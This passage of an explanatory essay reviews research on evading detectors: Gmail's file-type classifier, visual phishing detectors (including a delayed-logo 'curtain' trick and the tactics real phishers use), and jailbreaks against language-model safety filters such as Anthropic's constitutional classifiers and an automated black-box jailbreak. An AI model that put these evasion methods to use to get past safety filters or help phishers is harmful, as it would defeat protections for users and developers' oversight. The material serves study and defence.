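The key protects against attacks designed on the public model or on substitutes, but not against an attacker who steals both the key and the private model, or who tests enough files on the real system. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and report that an attacker who works directly on the target does better than one who relies on attacks transferring from another model.

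How much this matters depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. *PubDef* (2023), which proposes a defence against transfer attacks from public models, assumes that attackers can't make repeated queries. It argues that this is especially reasonable for malware detection, because a failed attack immediately gives the attacker away. The assumption seems to fit email rather poorly. A sender can open a second account, as Nasr and colleagues did, and see whether the message arrives. Google can close suspicious accounts and limit how often they send, but the attacker may only lose an account.

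A 20% success rate also gives an attacker who keeps trying reasonable odds. If ten altered files each had an independent 20% chance of fooling Magika, the chance of at least one success would be $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The attempts wouldn't be fully independent, and each file would still have to get past Gmail's other checks. Even so, a defence with this success rate needs limits on repeated attempts.

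Research on other detectors shows how much queries can help attackers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Black Box*, tested 11 antivirus products and found that detection depended on fewer than 20 bytes in over 93% of the malware samples they examined. Two general evasion methods succeeded 9% and 21% of the time on average. When the researchers used the products' detection results to train models that could locate the important bytes, the average success rate rose to 84%. But they ran the products on their own computers with no limit on queries, which an attacker couldn't do with Gmail.

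In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a program to alter Android malware using only a detector's final verdicts. It evaded seven research detectors 78.8% of the time on average. What it learned also helped it evade detectors it had not practised on, and training detectors on its attacks made them more robust to other attacks as well. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) found that most of the ten leading antivirus products resisted altered malware well, but some other products on VirusTotal were highly vulnerable.

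### Whether the defence carries over

The Gmail study is good evidence that working on a concrete threat can improve security. The team identified the weak component, found which attacks worked within the rules of real file formats, and rejected defences that reduced accuracy too much for a service of Gmail's size. The study also relied heavily on general research. Its search method came from work on language models, and the ideas of fooling many substitute models at once and using secret keys came largely from work on images. The team had advantages that most researchers lack, including Magika's test files and permission to attack Gmail.

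Nasr and colleagues doubt that their defence will carry over easily to the malware scanners. They think it works because file types differ so much that their patterns survive some scrambling. The signs that separate a malicious PDF from a harmless one may be subtler, and a model trained on scrambled bytes might miss them. They leave this for future experiments. The key protects the model that chooses the scanner, but there is no evidence yet that it could protect the scanners themselves.

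Koch and colleagues tested a tool that removes the spare bytes from images instead of hiding how the model processes them. It opens an image and writes a clean copy containing only what is needed to display it. This disarmed all 392 image polyglots they tried. It should also discard any changes an attacker has made to an image's comments, however they were made. It doesn't help with formats such as JavaScript, where the harmful code is the content of the file.

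## Phishing pages that must pass a detector and convince a person

A phishing page imitates a bank, shop or email provider so that visitors will type in their passwords. To work, it needs enough of the brand's look to be recognisable and a form to collect the password, and it must not alarm the visitor. It also has to get past the software that browsers and security companies use to block such pages. The attacker therefore wants

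$$\text{any page } x \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{payload}(x) = 1, \quad s(x) \le \tau, \quad f(x) = \text{benign}$$

where $\text{payload}(x) = 1$ if the page can collect a password in the brand's name. As before, $s(x)$ is the share of people who would suspect the page, and $\tau$ is the most suspicion the attacker can afford.

A phisher gains nothing from a visitor who doesn't believe the page is real. The logo is a large part of what convinces visitors, but many detectors also check for it. Removing the logo from a fake PayPal login page, for example, may evade the detector but make visitors suspicious.

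*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes two decisions in a row. Software decides whether to display the page, and if it does, the person decides whether to trust it. People sometimes catch what the software misses. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues) studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months and had then been reported by their recipients. Because every message in the collection was reported, it leaves out those that nobody noticed.

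### How a visual detector decides

The simplest defence is a blocklist of known phishing addresses, which can't stop a page that went up an hour ago. Visual detectors start from the idea that a page that looks like PayPal's but isn't on one of PayPal's domains is probably a fake. Yuan, Rado and colleagues (2026), in *I can’t recognize (yet)*, describe the steps in PhishIntention, a research detector that resembles some commercial ones:

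1. It opens the suspicious address automatically and takes a screenshot after about two seconds.
2. A neural network finds the logo in the screenshot.
3. The program compares this logo with a reference list of about 4,000 logos from 277 brands.
4. If the closest match is similar enough, the program checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand. A mismatch suggests phishing.

PhishIntention also checks whether the page asks for login details, which Phishpedia, an earlier detector, does not. VisualPhishNet compares the whole screenshot with screenshots of protected sites, and PhishLLM uses a language model to identify the brand the page represents.

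If PhishIntention finds no match, it labels the page harmless. Flagging every unmatched page would block most of the web, because most websites have nothing to do with any of the 277 brands. But this default makes evasion easier, because the attacker only has to prevent a match and doesn't have to make the page resemble anything harmless.

### Detectors against real pages

These detectors did well in the papers that introduced them. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, gave seven detectors the same information about brands and tested them on real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. Six ran on the full set of 451,514 pages. The researchers measured false alarms on 2,500 snapshots of 100 popular legitimate sites. The table shows detection rates with an updated reference list.

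| Detector | What it compares | Phishing caught, brands on its list | Phishing caught, all brands | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | Logos | 66.2% | 52.7% | 0% |
| Phishpedia | Logos | 88.0% | 70.5% | 16.2% |
| Involution | Logos | 84.8% | 66.7% | 4.0% |
| PhishZoo | Screenshots with logos | 86.4% | 86.3% | 93.9% |
| VisualPhishNet | Whole screenshots | 40.6% | 41.3% | 13.5% |
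| EMD | Whole screenshots | 31.3% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

PhishZoo's high detection rate means little, since it flagged nearly every page, including legitimate ones. PhishIntention raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the phishing pages. The researchers capped each group of similar-looking pages at 1,000, so these rates aren't the share of all phishing pages that each detector would catch.

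Adding about 100 newer logos to the original 3,064 on Phishpedia's reference list raised its detection rate for brands on the list from 74.5% to 88.0%. Visitors recognise a company's logo from last year or last week, but the detector may not have either version.

Ji and colleagues also examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some pages had no logo, while others had changed its colour. One spelled "facebook" in capitals in a different typeface. Other pages had no login form for PhishIntention to find. In a smaller sample with one page from each group, 2,155 of 4,190 pages lacked one. The first page doesn't need a login form because a phisher can ask for the password one click later.

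A phisher who will take anyone's password can also imitate a brand that isn't on a detector's list. This may reduce the number of victims, because these lists cover the brands that phishers most often imitate. Switching brands isn't an option for a phisher who wants the passwords of one bank's customers.

### What the phishers had done

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined whether attackers outside the laboratory use the mathematical methods in research papers. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then asked a security company for data from the phishing detector it was running.

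In July 2022 alone, there were about 9,000 phishing pages on which the detector was unsure, and experts had to review them by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, and the project's website offers screenshots of 100 pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts of the apparent tactics:

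| Apparent tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |

The counts add up to 119, so some pages combined tactics. Anyone with basic image-editing software could use most of them, and phishers have known about them for decades.

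The sample shows that crude changes can confuse a commercial detector, but it can't show how common each tactic is, because the researchers selected the pages. It also can't show whether a flaw such as a blurry logo is deliberate or just the result of bad copying.

More sophisticated attacks are also hard to rule out because all the pages came from cases where the detector was unsure. If a phisher used gradients and the attack worked well, the detector would confidently label the page harmless and nobody would review it. Carefully calculated noise would also be hard to spot in a screenshot. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues write in the slides for their talk, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

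Apruzzese and colleagues give another reason to expect simple methods. Many security systems are what they call "invisible", meaning that outsiders can't see the output and may learn about a decision late or never. A phisher whose page gets no visitors can't easily tell whether a detector blocked it or people ignored the email, so it's hard to improve the page by trial and error.

In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the winners may well have spent more time. Research papers rarely account for that time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in money, and none included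 people's work.

### Which fakes people noticed

Draganovic and colleagues tested the second decision with real pages that had got past a security company's detector. They recruited 126 people, mostly from German-speaking countries, for a "Website Content Perception Survey" that didn't mention phishing. Participants saw screenshots of 18 phishing pages and two genuine ones, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that each showed a popular brand's page.

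Participants rated the phishing pages about 4 on average. The first five pages, mostly excellent copies, averaged about 4.5. Near the end, participants were much less sure about a Netflix sign-up page that looked nothing like the original. Those with a strong interest in computing were about as trusting as the others at first but more sceptical over the last ten pages.

The researchers showed the best fakes first so that obvious ones wouldn't raise suspicion early. This makes the study more realistic in one way, but nobody can separate the effect of growing suspicion from that of declining page quality. The question was also rather indirect, since someone could agree that a screenshot shows a PayPal page without being willing to log in. The study included only two genuine pages and no ordinary phishing pages, so it can't show whether evading the detector made the fakes less convincing.

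Yuan, Hao and colleagues made that comparison in the 2024 study that reprinted the list of tactics. They showed 470 people 15 pages each and told them the task was to detect phishing. Half of the participants saw seven genuine pages and eight ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, the eight phishing pages had all evaded a detector. The researchers had altered four of these, and the other four were real ones from the collection of 100.

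The researchers' own pages had to evade a detector they had built, which used features of the page's code and caught 98% of unaltered phishing pages. They made four kinds of change:

- a row of small images at the bottom of the page
- typing errors in the text
- a password box that showed the password
- a new background image

Typing errors made the phishing pages significantly easier to notice. The other three changes did not, so those pages fooled people about as well as ordinary phishing did. People tended to overlook a new background even though it changed far more of the page than a few misspelled words did. As with altered photographs and text, the size of a change was a poor predictor of how suspicious it looked.

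People spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. This suggests that some of the crude changes that confuse a detector also make people suspicious. But only 28 of the 100 pages imitated brands included in the study, so the result may depend on those particular pages.

Both studies found that people who knew a brand better were worse at spotting fakes of it. In the survey by Draganovic and colleagues, this may partly reflect differences in the quality of the fakes. Both Instagram pages were very good copies, and 93% of participants knew Instagram, while both Uber pages were poor copies, and only 44% knew Uber. Yuan, Hao and colleagues, who used a different set of pages, suspect that overconfidence is the cause.

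A third study, *From ML to LLM* (2024), generated altered phishing pages automatically. A detector based on a language model that can also process images resisted them better than other detectors, but some still evaded it, and many also fooled people.

### A logo that loads late

All of these changes affect what the page looks like. Yuan, Rado and colleagues changed when it looks that way. Their pages ended up as complete copies, but the logo took a few seconds to appear, and the detector had already taken its screenshot. If $x(t)$ is what the page shows at time $t$, the attacker wants

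$$f(x(t_s)) = \text{benign} \quad \text{and} \quad x(t_v) \text{ to convince the victim}$$

where $t_s$ is when the detector takes its screenshot and $t_v$ is when the victim decides whether to log in. Most research on visual detectors assumes that these two images are the same. The researchers reviewed 24 papers on such detectors and found that only three said how long the detector waits before taking its screenshot. In all three it was about two seconds. Some papers mentioned that attackers could exploit the loading process, but none had tested it.

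The attacker in this study can't query the detector or see its decisions, and needs to know only roughly when the detector takes a screenshot. The researchers wrote a short program with two effects. The "curtain" reveals an image gradually from top to bottom, and "pixelation" starts with a blocky version that sharpens. Many honest websites load images in similar ways.

They began with 991 recent phishing pages, of which PhishIntention detected 125. After they removed pages that no longer loaded properly, 24 remained. They applied 20 combinations of the two effects to the logo on every page. On the ten pages with background images, they also applied each combination to the background alone and to the logo and background together. This produced 880 altered pages. The table shows how many of the 24 pages each detector caught when the curtain covered only the logo.

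| Detector | Unaltered | Logo hidden | Top 25% visible | Top 50% visible | Top 75% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Phishpedia | 17 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| PhishLLM | 22 | 1 | 5 | 16 | 18 |
| VisualPhishNet | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 17 |

With a quarter of the logo visible, detection fell to 0% for PhishIntention, 4% for Phishpedia and 21% for PhishLLM. The paper's introduction instead gives 0% for the first two and 30% for PhishLLM. The 30% appears to be 100% minus the attack's success rate, which excludes pages that PhishLLM missed even without the attack.

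Pixelation was less effective. Even with the coarsest pixelation, PhishIntention caught nine of the 24 pages and Phishpedia caught seven, partly because large logos stayed recognisable.

VisualPhishNet did slightly better when the logo was missing because it mistook a fake Outlook page for a PayPal page. It had missed the page when the logo was present. Without the logo, the layout closely matched PayPal's, and the page wasn't on a PayPal domain, so the detector flagged it. Matching a page to the wrong brand is not much of a defence, even when the page is correctly flagged. When the curtain hid both the logo and the background, VisualPhishNet missed six of the ten pages that had backgrounds.

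The evidence is strong for the logo-based detectors, because the effect was large and the reason for it is clear. However, the 880 pages are all versions of the same 24, so they cover a narrower range of phishing pages than 880 separate pages would. PhishIntention also scored perfectly on the unaltered pages only because of how they were selected. It had missed 866 of the original 991 pages before any were altered, mostly because the brands weren't on its list or the pages were too new.

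A test that altered finished screenshots could not have revealed this weakness. When the logo is completely hidden, the logo comparison is right to find no match, because the screenshot contains no logo. Adversarial training would have to teach the detector to recognise a logo that isn't there. A proof that the detector resisted every small change to the screenshot would still be correct, but the victim never has to judge that image.

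### Whether people mind the wait

Yuan, Rado and colleagues then showed videos of loading pages to 247 people in the US. The first part of the survey didn't mention phishing. Participants watched five pairs of videos and rated how similar the loading looked. In each pair, one page loaded in one second and the other took two to five.

Participants called 73% of the pairs identical or similar. The share they called "not similar" was 3% with a two-second delay, 7% at three seconds, 12% at four and 9% at five. The researchers conclude that people start to notice at four seconds. That threshold looks uncertain, since the increase from two to three seconds was also statistically significant and the share fell again at five. Even at four seconds, participants called about 69% of the pairs identical or similar. A real victim would find the delay harder to notice, because they would have no normal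 version to compare it with.

In the second part, the researchers warned participants that phishers might tamper with the loading process, then asked each participant to rate their trust in 25 altered pages. Of the 6,175 ratings, 72% were "trust" or "somewhat trust". The researchers take this to mean that 72% of the pages deceived people.

That conclusion goes too far, because none of the 25 videos showed a page loading normally, so nobody knows how much these participants would have trusted an unaltered page. The question also described each page as belonging to a "well-known website", which may have encouraged trust. Comparisons between the altered pages are more informative. When both effects covered the logo and background, trust fell from 72% with a two-second delay to 57% with a five-second delay. Trust was 83% for a pixelated logo with a two-second delay. A longer delay therefore seems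 to lose the phisher some victims, but far from all.

The two experiments don't quite match either. If a curtain rises steadily over four seconds, a screenshot at two seconds will include about half the logo, and PhishLLM caught 16 of the 24 pages at that stage. A phisher could evade it more reliably by hiding the logo completely until just after the screenshot and then revealing it quickly.

Phishers may already be using delays. Yuan, Rado and colleagues found several partly loaded pages among the 100 screenshots from the commercial detector, including a fake Microsoft login with an incomplete background. They can't tell whether the phishers intended the partial loading or whether it caused the detector's uncertainty. They also cite a 2019 analysis that found phishing pages designed to load slowly.

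Yuan, Rado and colleagues also opened their altered pages in Google Chrome for at least 30 seconds each and got no warnings. This test is less informative because they don't report trying the unaltered pages, which Chrome might have missed too. Miao (2023) found that a page must get past two classifiers to evade Chrome's built-in detector, and that an old technique still worked against one of them.

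### A warning in the browser

Detectors could wait longer before taking the screenshot, but security companies check huge numbers of addresses, and waiting three or four times as long would delay their blocklists. A phisher who learned the new timing could also extend the delay. Scanning for the code that causes the delay would catch the researchers' own program, but phishers could write it in too many other ways for a scan to catch them all.

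Yuan, Rado and colleagues instead built an extension for Chrome. Like other defences outside the classifier, it leaves the original detector unchanged. It takes a screenshot every second for five seconds while the user views the page, and sends each one to a logo-finding program that can run on the user's computer. If a logo appears that wasn't in the previous screenshot, the extension warns the user but doesn't block the page.

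In a test on one altered version of each of the 24 pages, the extension gave a warning for 23. The logo program crashed on the other. The researchers didn't report a test on harmless pages, which matters more for judging whether the extension is usable. Legitimate sites also load logos late, particularly on slow connections, and many show advertisements that change. Users can choose trusted sites for the extension to ignore, but if it keeps interrupting them elsewhere, they will probably learn to dismiss the warning.

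The researchers acknowledge that a phisher could adapt by showing the logo only after the fifth screenshot. The page would then have no logo for more than five seconds, longer than any delay in the user study, and some visitors would presumably leave. The phisher could keep some of them by showing a plain "Continue" button and loading the logo only when someone clicks it.

The phisher still has to convince the victim before the victim types a password, so a browser could take its screenshot and run the usual logo and domain checks when someone clicks on a password box. This would remove most of the phisher's benefit from a delay and avoid warnings on pages that never ask for a password. It would not help detect pages that imitate brands missing from the reference list.

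## Safety filters on language models

Someone who wants dangerous help from an AI chatbot has to get past its safeguards. Developers train the language model behind the chatbot to refuse some requests, and some add filters, which are separate classifiers that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and can block the answer. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets a forbidden answer despite these safeguards.

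If $M(x)$ is the model's answer to the request $x$, the attacker wants

$$\text{any } x \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{payload}(M(x)) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x, M(x)) = \text{benign}$$

where $\text{payload}(M(x)) = 1$ if the answer is correct and useful for the harm the attacker has in mind. A spammer's payload is in the message the spammer sends, but here it is in the reply. The attacker is content-constrained and can word the request in any way, in any language and at any length, because there is no original request to stay close to. A refusal or a wrong answer is worth nothing.

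Looking ordinary hardly matters, because nobody reads most conversations as they happen. A request can be much stranger than a spam message, since only the model has to make sense of it. The company may still check its records later, so a strange request could cost the attacker an account. (A saboteur who wants harmless pictures to trip a filter does need them to look normal, because other people have to choose to use them.)

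### No formal definition of harm

In "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Rando and colleagues argue that problems like this are less clearly defined than the norm-bounded game, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. Unlike the size of a change to a picture, "harmful" has no formal definition. Early studies searched the model's answer for certain phrases to judge whether it was harmful. Most now use a second language model as the judge, which leaves the definition of "harmful" to that model.

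The attacker's options are also hard to limit. An image's correct label depends on the image, but a language model should never give certain answers, whatever the input, so there is no obvious starting input from which to measure the attacker's changes. Yet some attacks that technically succeed are pointless, such as asking the model to repeat harmful text the user supplied.

Attacks and defences are harder to develop for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient of the loss, but text is made of separate symbols that can't be changed by tiny amounts, and nobody has a loss function for harm. According to Rando and colleagues, human experts therefore find better attacks than programs. Defenders can't train against the worst case if no program can find it, and they can't prove a guarantee over a set of inputs that nobody has defined.

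Many automated judges used in evaluations count any answer that isn't a refusal, even a harmless one, as a successful attack. A filter that works much like the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment.

Rando and colleagues recommend that papers state whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. In their view, an attack that exposes a real vulnerability can be valuable even on a loosely defined problem, when the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend formal problems on which progress can be measured, as researchers did with small changes to pixels.

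The first half of this advice fits with starting from concrete threats, but the second half is a defense of toy problems. Rando and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that the work looks harder because researchers have finally turned to real security. Both views could be true. A real problem is worth solving even if progress is hard to measure, but when it is, nobody should be very confident about how much there has been.

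### A filter for one subject

Much of the vagueness comes from trying to prevent every kind of harm at once. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters for a much narrower danger, which is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, concentrated on universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions in a field.

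Sharma and colleagues were most worried about people without expertise, who can't tell when an answer is wrong and would need help with nearly every step of a complicated process. If such a person gets a good enough answer to each step with probability $p$, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through all $N$ steps is $p^N$. With $p = 0.6$ and ten steps, that is about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because a method that works on one step will probably work on the rest, so the steps are no longer independent. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model that also allows for partial answers, and describe it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

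The filters learn from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and scaling up the production of restricted chemicals is forbidden. The training works roughly as follows:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse writes requests in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers.
2. Programs translate and reword these examples and combine them with known jailbreak methods.
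3. A language model invents further attacks.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless requests and answers, so that the filters learn what to let through.
5. One classifier learns to judge requests, and another learns to judge answers.

Developers can train safety filters on a large sample of harmful requests generated by a language model, so they don't have to describe the whole set of such requests. This is adversarial training without a norm constraint on the attacks. The filters may still miss attacks unlike anything in the sample.

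The second classifier scores the answer after each token, which is a word or part of a word, and stops the answer if the score gets too high. By the end of training, the score of an unfinished answer is the highest it has reached so far:

$$p(t_{1:T}) = \max_{\tau \le T} \sigma(z(t_{1:\tau}))$$

Here $t_{1:\tau}$ is the first $\tau$ tokens, $z$ is the classifier's raw output and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. Adding harmless text at the end can't lower the score, just as a program can't lower its score in the monotonic malware detector that reads a log. The guarantee is weaker than the malware detector's, because text near the start of an answer can change how the classifier scores what follows.

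### Paying people to break it

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developers can learn from it. They invited 405 people and estimate that 183 actively participated, spending about 4,700 hours in total. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak.

A language model graded each answer against a list of points that an unrestricted model typically included. An answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unrestricted model's. Participants could usually resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

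None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at that level. Nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

However, the prototype was too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a smaller system with better training data and a longer list of permitted content. It blocked over 95% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

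The drop from 44% to 0.38% overstates the improvement because the second system's rules covered only chemical weapons. With the original subject matter, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic. The 0.38% also represents about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the increase in refusals was larger for chemistry questions. No human red-teamers had targeted the improved system at that point. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, had found one universal jailbreak against the first generation of filters.

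### The second generation

Attackers had learned to make a request and its answer look harmless when read separately. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used an "exchange classifier", which reads the two together. This filter needed about 50% more compute than the earlier design, so they also looked for ways to reduce it.

Their final system begins with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the guarded model already computes while writing its answer. This costs almost nothing. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

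$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

As with Magika in Gmail, a model that uses little compute selects which inputs go to the more thorough one, so an attacker who fools the probe completely doesn't have to fool the larger classifier. But the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier on recorded jailbreak attempts, so it isn't an obvious weak point.

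The table compares four designs. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's on more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Red-teaming queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
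| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The savings in computation are large and easy to measure. The evidence that the last design is the most robust is weaker. If it were no better than the first, testers would have been expected to find three or four serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming the queries were independent. Cunningham and colleagues also contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%.

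No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

By May 2026, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking could evade Anthropic's deployed biology filters through black-box trial and error. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on 25 harmful requests to each of three Claude models. It evaded the filter 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Rando and colleagues' point that human experts find the best attacks therefore no longer holds for this kind of filter. As in Gmail, limiting repeated attempts may help.

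### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity as well as biology. When a filter triggers, a less capable model answers instead, so an attacker still gets a reply, but with a smaller payload.

SC Media reports that participants in a public bug bounty made about 100,000 attempts, over an estimated 1,000 hours of work, and found no universal jailbreak. They did find two jailbreaks that worked only on particular, simpler tasks. Governments and outside groups took part in thousands of hours of further testing, and Anthropic said in June that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. These results seem to mainly concern cybersecurity, so they are little evidence that the weakness in the biology filters is gone.

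The filters were also much broader than the earlier ones. Anthropic said at launch that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average across all users doesn't show how specialists were affected. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the launch version deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. The company then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution with advice from experts and retraining the classifier. In August it reported about 85% fewer switches to the weaker model on biology. Fable 5 still didn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it was still unusable for professional biology research.

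A classifier can't easily tell which answers to block, because the same answer can help a vaccine researcher or someone making a weapon. In much of biology and cybersecurity, whether a model should answer depends on who is asking. Some researchers think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks because a model must never give certain answers, and this may be true of the most dangerous ones. Anthropic has responded partly by checking users instead of requests. Its *System Card* (2026), published in September, describes one model released as Fable 5.1 for general use and as Mythos 5.1 with fewer safeguards.

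### How much of the answer survives

An attacker who gets past a filter gains nothing if the answer is wrong. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts to a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had reworded the questions until these were no longer about anything dangerous. The most successful reports also relied mainly on weaknesses in the grading. Some participants turned the question into a more innocent one, and others got very long answers that happened to include enough of the points listed for grading.

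Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way to measure this loss without having to judge whether an answer is dangerous. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, in mathematics and biology, and then used eight kinds of jailbreak to get the answers anyway. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's usual accuracy that disappears:

$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

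$\text{BaseUtil}$ is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone teaches it to refuse. $\text{JailUtil}$ is the share it gets right after a jailbreak, counting only the questions it doesn't refuse.

One model answered 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly without a jailbreak, but only about 8% with the jailbreak that hurt accuracy most, a relative drop of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and attacks that got past refusals equally often could reduce it by very different amounts. A success rate based only on refusals can therefore make a nearly useless attack look as dangerous as a very good one.

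The jailbreak tax, the loss in performance that a jailbreak causes, may provide less protection in more capable models when a filter fails. Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax was about as high for a large model as for smaller ones, but Zhu and colleagues found that among newer models it was lower for more capable ones. Zhu's team tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five sets of science questions. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 7.7% for the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to reason. The automated attack that evaded the biology filters reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only about 2%.

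This is partly because weaker models often failed to understand the disguised request. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. The tax was higher on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test of a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%. But these are averages over many jailbreaks, and an attacker can choose the one with the lowest tax. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers not rely on the tax in their safety arguments.

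### Help the attacker could get elsewhere

A correct answer may still give the attacker nothing new. Let $u(y)$ be how far the answer $y$ advances the attacker's plan, and let $b$ be how far the attacker could get with other available tools. A reasonable definition of a harmful payload is then

$$\text{payload}(y) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad u(y) > b$$

In June 2026, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. The researchers had got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone for over two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass revealed no dangerous new ability, because every weaker model the company tested could produce the same exploit code. The company nevertheless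 trained a new filter that blocks the method over 99% of the time but also flags more harmless programming requests.

Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. It rates a jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If the jailbreak adds nothing, scoring stops. The draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

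Whether an answer is harmful depends on the date and on what other models can do, and a filter can't tell either from the text. Requiring a jailbreak to provide meaningful assistance is sensible, but it also gives companies a convenient defence. When a well-known hacker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and posted screenshots, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to meet that standard. Readers can't settle such a disagreement from screenshots, and Anthropic has an interest in the outcome. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for scoring jailbreaks, which may help if people outside the company also do the scoring.

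### The dangers a filter leaves out

A filter for one danger does not block others. Anthropic's cybersecurity filters, for instance, do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although separate filters block some of the topics that the cybersecurity filters leave out. A person who wants to cause harm and does not mind which kind can switch to a subject that no filter covers, just as a phisher can imitate a brand that isn't on a detector's list.

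It makes sense to protect against the most serious dangers first, because someone who switches from a biological weapon to an email scam will do far less damage. The method is also fairly easy to reuse. Sharma and colleagues adapted it to a new subject by writing a new constitution and generating new training data, without inventing a new kind of classifier. But every new subject needs its own experts and red-teaming, and every extra filter wrongly blocks some more requests.

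For other kinds of misuse, Anthropic has added a much broader check. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks Claude after each answer whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm it is, and how urgently a person should review it. On Fable 5, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. Since June it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

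These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If only 1 conversation in 1,000 were harmful, about 93% of the flags would be false alarms, so reviewers would depend heavily on the urgency scores. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer might also cause it to classify the conversation as harmless.

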